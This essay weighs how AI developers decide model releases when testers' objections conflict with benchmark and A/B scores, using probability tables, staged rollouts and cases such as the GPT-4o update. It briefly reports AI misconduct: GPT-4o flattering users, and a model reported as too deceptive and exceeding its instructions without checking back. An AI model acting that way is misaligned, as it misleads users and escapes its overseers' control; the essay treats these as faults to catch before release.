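OpenAI's post on GPT-4o, Anthropic's account of the Claude Code faults and METR's review of the Opus 4.6 survey each describe one episode in detail. None reports how often staff object to a release, how often managers overrule them or how those releases turn out.

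The Opus 4.6 survey comes closest to supplying such figures, because it at least gives the number of people asked. Five of the 16 gave a worrying answer, and after Anthropic contacted them, four changed it and one never answered directly. The months of public use that reassured METR suggest that the five worrying answers were false alarms, if those employees had understood the question. But they were forecasting what a model might be able to do, so their record is weak evidence about testers who have read a model's replies and found something wrong with them.

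## Which should decide a release?

When a tester objects to a model that has scored well, the developer must decide what to do without knowing how often such objections turn out to be right. The developer can follow the scores, let the tester block the launch, or delay the decision until someone finds out why the tester's judgment differs from the scores.

### Following the scores

The best-known argument for following the scores comes from website design. An article from the venture capital firm a16z recounts a talk by Ronny Kohavi, a specialist in A/B testing, where an audience of web professionals could not consistently pick the winning version of a page. Kohavi argues that companies should trust A/B tests over the highest-paid person's opinion, or "HiPPO". According to O'Reilly's *The Sobering Truth About the Impact of Your Business Ideas*, Microsoft has found that only about a third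 of its ideas improve results, and Netflix believes that 90% of its ideas are wrong.

These failure rates show that people are too optimistic about changes they propose. They are weaker evidence against a tester who objects to an update, because that tester is being pessimistic. Someone who had objected to every one of Microsoft's ideas on the grounds that it would bring no improvement would have been right about two-thirds of the time.

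Websites also have better measures of success than chatbots do. A restaurant booking site can count bookings, which are close to what its owners want, whereas a user may give a chatbot a thumbs-up only because it flattered them.

A fixed rule has the advantage of treating every model alike, including one the chief executive favors. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) proposes such a rule for applications built on language models. A new version launches if it reaches the required score on every quality measured, and the system rejects it if any score is far below target, for example under 70% of the required score. Engineers examine the near misses. But the rule would allow the launch of any model that passed everything, whatever a tester thought of it. It would have allowed the GPT-4o update unless sycophancy was one of the qualities measured.

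### Giving reviewers a veto

The main argument for letting reviewers block a launch is that a person can notice a fault nobody thought to measure. The programmer Simon Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake in April 2025 was trusting evaluations and A/B tests over its vibe checks. OpenAI later promised to let qualitative evidence block a launch, which comes close to giving reviewers a veto.

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over the model's behaviour. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model was too deceptive for the company and tended to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (New Vision, 2026) attributes the decision to internal testing. OpenAI had earlier promised to treat deception as a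 blocking fault, so the cancellation is good evidence that it meant the promise. It is weaker evidence that a tester's impression can stop a launch, because neither report describes how the company found the behaviour.

Some smaller developers already rely heavily on expert opinion. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) studied people who build products on language models. One participant found benchmarks "bordering on useless" for their purposes, and some teams repeatedly consulted the same experts to judge whether a product was improving.

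A veto is harder to apply when the experts disagree. Google released Gemini 4 on 30 September 2026 with impressive benchmark scores. The next day, *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* (Schoon, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that some employees had found it less good in real work. *追求“跑分”但“实测”平平，谷歌“新旗舰”Gemini 4被内部员工质疑* (鲍), a Chinese account of the same report, adds that one insider thought the model was weak at designing app and website interfaces. Another employee denied that it had trouble with real programming tasks, and Google called the criticism inaccurate. If each of these employees could have blocked the launch, the most pessimistic one would have decided it.

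### Investigating the disagreement

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, is the best-known defender of investigating the disagreement first. Fortune (2023) retells his story of a meeting where Amazon's figures showed that customers who phoned for help waited less than 60 seconds, although customers were complaining of long waits. Bezos called the number during the meeting and waited more than ten minutes.

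One call was enough because such a long wait was very unlikely if the figures were right. If waits averaged 60 seconds and followed the exponential distribution, a common model of waiting times, only about one caller in 22,000 would wait over ten minutes. A tester's remark that a model feels slightly off is much weaker evidence, because testers may say the same of many sound models.

The Datazed of Data Excellence's *Who needs data when you already have the answer?* quotes Jeff Bezos's rule that "When the data and the anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right." He gives no figures for "usually", but his conclusion doesn't depend on how often the anecdotes are right, since he goes on to say that people should examine the data rather than slavishly follow the anecdotes. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jeff Bezos*, he also warns against splitting the difference. If one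 person thinks a ceiling is 11 feet high and another thinks it is 12, they should measure it instead of agreeing on eleven and a half.

In *When Not to Trust a Published A/B Test*, Kohavi (2023) recommends scepticism towards published tests with surprising results, citing Twyman's law, the maxim that a figure that looks remarkable is usually wrong. A defender of A/B tests can therefore consistently want someone to check an unusually good result before acting on it.

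Several recent proposals turn this into a procedure. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) describes a release check for systems that answer questions from a collection of documents. Missing evidence never counts as a pass, and a consultant reviews every case that doesn't clearly pass. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) combines three sets of tests. A very bad result on any of them blocks the release, and a mixed result holds it until people investigate. So far, only one of the three sets blocks a release automatically.

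Investigating first may not settle the question, and the team then needs a default. If the default is to launch, managers in a hurry have a reason to investigate badly. How much this matters depends on how likely the objection was to be right.

### The chance that an objection is right

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of a company's updates are seriously flawed. Reviewers object to 70% of the flawed updates and 15% of the sound ones. The scores look good for 60% of the flawed updates and 90% of the sound ones. Suppose also that reviewers object to flawed updates equally often whether the scores are good or bad, and that the same is true for sound updates.

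Out of 1,000 updates, 50 are seriously flawed. The scores look good for 30 of these, and reviewers object to 21 of the 30. Of the 950 sound updates, 855 have good scores, and reviewers object to about 128 of them. Reviewers therefore object to about 149 updates with good scores, and 21 of those, or 14%, are seriously flawed.

Holding the update has the lower expected cost if

p × cost of a bad release > (1 − p) × cost of a needless delay

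where p is the chance of a serious flaw. With p at 14%, the company should hold if a bad release costs more than about six times as much as a needless delay. This assumes that the team uses the delay to find and fix the flaw. The table gives the result for every combination of signals.

| Reviewers | Scores | Chance of a serious flaw | Hold if a bad release costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| No objection | Good | 1.2% | 81 delays |
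| No objection | Bad | 6.9% | 13 delays |
| Objection | Good | 14% | 6 delays |
| Objection | Bad | 50% | 1 delay |

An 86% chance that the update is sound may not be enough to justify launching it. For a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, a serious flaw could easily do more than six times as much harm as another week on the older model.

The answer depends heavily on how often reviewers object to sound updates. The next table changes only that figure.

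| Sound updates that reviewers object to | Chance of a serious flaw, given an objection and good scores | Hold if a bad release costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33% | 2 delays |
| 15% | 14% | 6 delays |
| 30% | 7.6% | 12 delays |
| 50% | 4.7% | 20 delays |

If reviewers have a 50% false-alarm rate, their objection to a well-scored update leaves the chance of a flaw slightly below the 5% that applied before any testing. An objection from reviewers with a 5% false-alarm rate deserves a very different response, even if it is worded identically.

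A company should record every objection and how the update turned out, although the record will take years to become precise. If reviewers have objected to three of 20 sound updates, their true false-alarm rate could be from about 3% to 38%. The company can learn faster by giving reviewers old versions they have never used, with the names hidden, and comparing their objections with what happened after those versions launched.

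The signals may also not be independent, since a subtle flaw could fool both the scores and the reviewers. If reviewers object to only half of the flawed updates that score well, the chance that a high-scoring update they object to is flawed falls from 14% to about 10%. If they are especially good at noticing what the scores miss and object to 90% of those flawed updates, the chance rises to 17%. The false-alarm rate matters more than either change.

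### What an investigation adds

An investigation can make better use of the same reviewers. Suppose it catches 90% of serious flaws and wrongly blocks 3% of sound updates. These rates are close to those of the earlier business-plan test for detecting a large rise in flattery. The next table applies three rules to the same 1,000 updates.

| Rule | Flawed updates released, out of 50 | Sound updates blocked, out of 950 |
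|---|---|---|
| Launch if the scores are good | 30 | 95 |
| Launch if the scores are good and reviewers don't object | 9 | 223 |
| Investigate if scores and reviewers disagree, block if both are bad | 12 | 21 |

Investigating objections stops nearly as many flawed updates as the veto does and blocks less than a tenth as many sound ones. It requires 236 investigations, which briefly delay nearly one update in four. A company that updates a model every week might find this too many and could investigate only objections that come with an example.

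The result also depends on how well the company investigates. If the investigation catches only 30% of flaws, the company releases 28 flawed updates, hardly fewer than if it had followed the scores alone.

### A clear fault or a vague unease

A fault that a reviewer can reproduce is usually easy to investigate. If a new medical chatbot gives a child's dose for an adult when someone asks in Spanish, the team can confirm it in minutes. This is another case of the broken-leg exception, and the team shouldn't ignore it, however high the new model's average score is. The team should still check how the old model answers, because delaying the update won't help if the old model makes the same mistake more often.

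If the concern is a vague unease, the team first has to work out what to test, and it may guess wrong. Suppose an investigation takes a few days and costs a tenth as much as the long delay needed to retrain a model. The initial chance of a flaw is 14%.

If the investigation catches 90% of flaws, a clean result lowers the chance that the update is flawed to under 2%, and investigating is the best choice whenever a bad release is between about one and 52 times as bad as a long needless delay. If it catches 30%, a clean result leaves the chance at about 11%, and investigating is best only if a bad release is between about three and seven times as bad. In either case, below the range the company should launch without investigating, and above it the company should hold the update without waiting for the results.

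A clean result shouldn't reassure the developer just because the team worked hard to get it. If nobody could say what the tester had noticed, the doubt is almost as strong as before. In that case, bringing in other testers without telling them about the objection is more useful than running more of the tests the model has already passed.

*Results-Actionability Gap* suggests many developers already use hands-on testing in this way. One participant described starting with vibe checks to learn what to look for in a model's answers, then building structured tests for those things.

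### Average quality and rare harm

If a reviewer reads 50 pairs of answers and finds the new model's prose a little dull, but 53% of 20,000 users comparing the same two models preferred the new one, the developer should normally follow the users. The question is about average taste, and one reviewer is a tiny sample of it. The exception is when a known bias, such as a preference for longer answers, could explain the three-point margin above 50%.

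The case is different if the reviewer finds that the new model sometimes tells people to stop taking prescribed medicine. Suppose this happens in one conversation in 10,000. Even if users reject every such answer, the win rate falls by at most 0.01 percentage points. But a service with 10 million conversations a day would give this advice 1,000 times a day. The score can measure average preference perfectly and still provide almost no evidence about this harm.

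*MERCI Cards* (2026), which proposes a way to evaluate language models for high-stakes uses, requires a model to reach a minimum on each quality separately, so an excellent style can't make up for dangerous advice. Under its proposal, experts keep reviewing any quality on which an AI judge's scores differ from people's, and they leave the others to the judge.

However, too many separate minimums would stop nearly every release. If a sound model has a 5% chance of failing each of 20 independent tests by bad luck, it has a 64% chance of failing at least one. *AGO AI Quality Gate* deals with this by giving failures different consequences. Some only appear in the report, others send the case to a person, and only critical violations, such as leaking personal data, block the release. Even these limits need to be checked against expert judgement before they can stop a launch, as *Evaluating Enterprise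 Analytics Agents* (2026) recommends.

### Releases that cannot be undone

A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it. *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) describes companies doing this within days of launch. After a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), anyone may have a copy. The company can publish a better version but can't make people switch to it.

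Suppose that one day of a flawed model in full use does as much damage as a needless delay. If the chance of a flaw is 14%, the developer should hold the release only when a flawed model would do more than about six times the damage of a delay. If the developer would withdraw a hosted model after five days, a flawed one would do five times the damage, so launching is slightly better. If people would keep using a published model long enough to do 100 days' worth of damage, the developer should clearly hold it, even though the objection and the scores are the same.

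OpenAI did roughly this in 2025 when it delayed its open model. Samaa TV quotes Aidan Clark, the vice president in charge of the model, as calling its capability "phenomenal" but saying that the company had a high bar for an open model and needed more time.

Rolling back a hosted model doesn't undo what people did on its advice, such as stopping a medicine or quarrelling with a relative. Withdrawing a model can also hurt people who liked it, as the complaints over GPT-4o's replacement showed. If a fault could cause lasting harm within hours, a developer should be almost as cautious about updating a hosted model as about publishing weights.

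*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends sorting changes by risk before testing them. The risk level determines how widely and for how long to release the change at first, who must approve it and who can roll it back. This keeps a team from deciding that a change was low-risk after seeing a result it doesn't like.

### Good reviews and bad scores

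If reviewers approve an update with bad scores, the illustrative chance of a flaw is 6.9%, about half the chance when they object to an update with good scores. That difference depends on the assumed figures and could easily be reversed. But reviewers who object are reacting to something they saw, while those who approve may simply have missed a problem, and a small decline spread across many tasks is hard for anyone to see.

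Reviewers' approval should therefore count for more when they can explain the bad score. SDXL's poor FID had a good explanation, since FID doesn't measure how much people like a picture. Anthropic had no explanation for the 3% drop that followed the word limits in Claude Code's system prompt, so it was right to withdraw the limits at once. A team that discards scores only when they are bad will launch nearly everything, so teams should decide which scores count before seeing them.

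### Making a veto safe

For severe and irreversible harms, some developers will want a veto even though it stops many sound updates. They can block fewer sound updates by requiring two reviewers to object independently. Suppose six reviewers each object to 5% of sound updates and half of flawed ones. If any one of them can block an update, they will block 26% of sound updates and 98% of flawed ones. If two must object, they will block 3% of sound updates and 89% of flawed ones. These figures hold only if the reviewers reach their views separately.

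A veto also lets a few employees impose their taste on everyone who uses the model. Reviewers who dislike emojis could keep them from millions of people who enjoy them. The company can prevent this by limiting the veto to faults that its published rules describe. OpenAI's Model Spec discourages sycophancy, so a tester could block a model for flattering users, but the company would weigh objections to a merely cheerful tone against user preferences, as usual.

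Pressure on the reviewers is harder to prevent. Bezos said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that people are social animals who find it uncomfortable to contradict a group. He speaks last in meetings, and ideally the most junior person speaks first, because even strong-willed colleagues start to doubt themselves once they hear his opinion. He also wants deadlocked people to take the dispute to their boss rather than argue until one of them is exhausted. A tester arguing with a whole product team would probably tire before the team did.

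Reviewers with a veto will object too readily if they are blamed for bad launches but never for delays, and will keep quiet if they are blamed for delays. Judging them on their record over many releases is fairer.

The reviewer should put the objection in writing, with examples and the result that would lead them to withdraw it. The objection can lapse after a fixed time, perhaps five working days, unless the investigation supports it or the possible harm is severe. A senior manager, preferably one whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch date, might still overrule it, but only by writing down why. Writing this down takes an honest manager an hour and gives the company a record of overruled objections.

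Blocked releases need a record too. *MERCI Cards* treats stopping without a release as a legitimate outcome and asks the team to note which qualities fell short and why. When a better model becomes available, the team can reconsider the decision without reconstructing the reasons from memory.

### What a staged rollout can catch

A staged rollout seems to let the developer avoid the dispute by releasing the new model to a few users first, often called the canary group, and seeing whether the spot checks or the preference scores were right.

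A trial on live traffic works best for common faults that show up in the measurements. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* points out that a change can do well on a carefully chosen set of test documents but fail on the odd ones that real users send. A trial can reveal such failures before the change reaches everyone, as well as crashes, slow answers and sudden rises in cost.

Rare faults may not appear in the canary group. If 1% of a service's 100,000 users get the new model, the group has 1,000 people. A fault that affects one user in 5,000 has an 82% chance of affecting none of them, although it will affect about 20 people after the full launch. Faults that take time to develop can also be missed. tianpan.co (2026), a software blog, describes a hospital system that ignored that patients had recently stopped taking certain medicines. The failure depended on information from several sessions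 and was discovered only after the rollout.

Testing a release on a canary group won't reveal a fault that users like if the developer measures only what users like. The GPT-4o update had already won its A/B test, so releasing it to 5% of users for a week and taking the same measurements would probably have produced equally good results. If staff had also read conversations from that week and looked for flattery, they might have found it while 95% of users still had the old model.

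To learn how ordinary people will use a model, the developer also has to pick early users at random. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and kept its most powerful cybersecurity abilities for a small group of trusted testers. This limits misuse, but such organisations are a poor guide to how a lonely teenager will use the model.

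Both models should also run at the same time. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that research on staged releases mostly concerns ordinary software, with little formal study of how they work for models whose inputs are changing. If a developer compares the new model's first week with the old model's last week, the start of the school term could look like a change in quality.

When several changes are rolled out in stages at the same time, they can mask one another's effects. The three Claude Code faults of spring 2026 affected different parts of the traffic on different schedules, and Anthropic found that together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. If the company had rolled out one change at a time, it could have compared users who had the change with those who didn't.

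Finally, the developer has to decide in advance what would stop the rollout. Checking the results repeatedly makes false alarms more likely, so *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends either statistics designed for repeated checks or fixed limits. If a tester has objected, one of those limits should concern the fault the tester described. For suspected flattery, staff could read 200 random conversations from each model before every increase in users, and go back to the old model if the new one praises bad ideas more often by an agreed margin.
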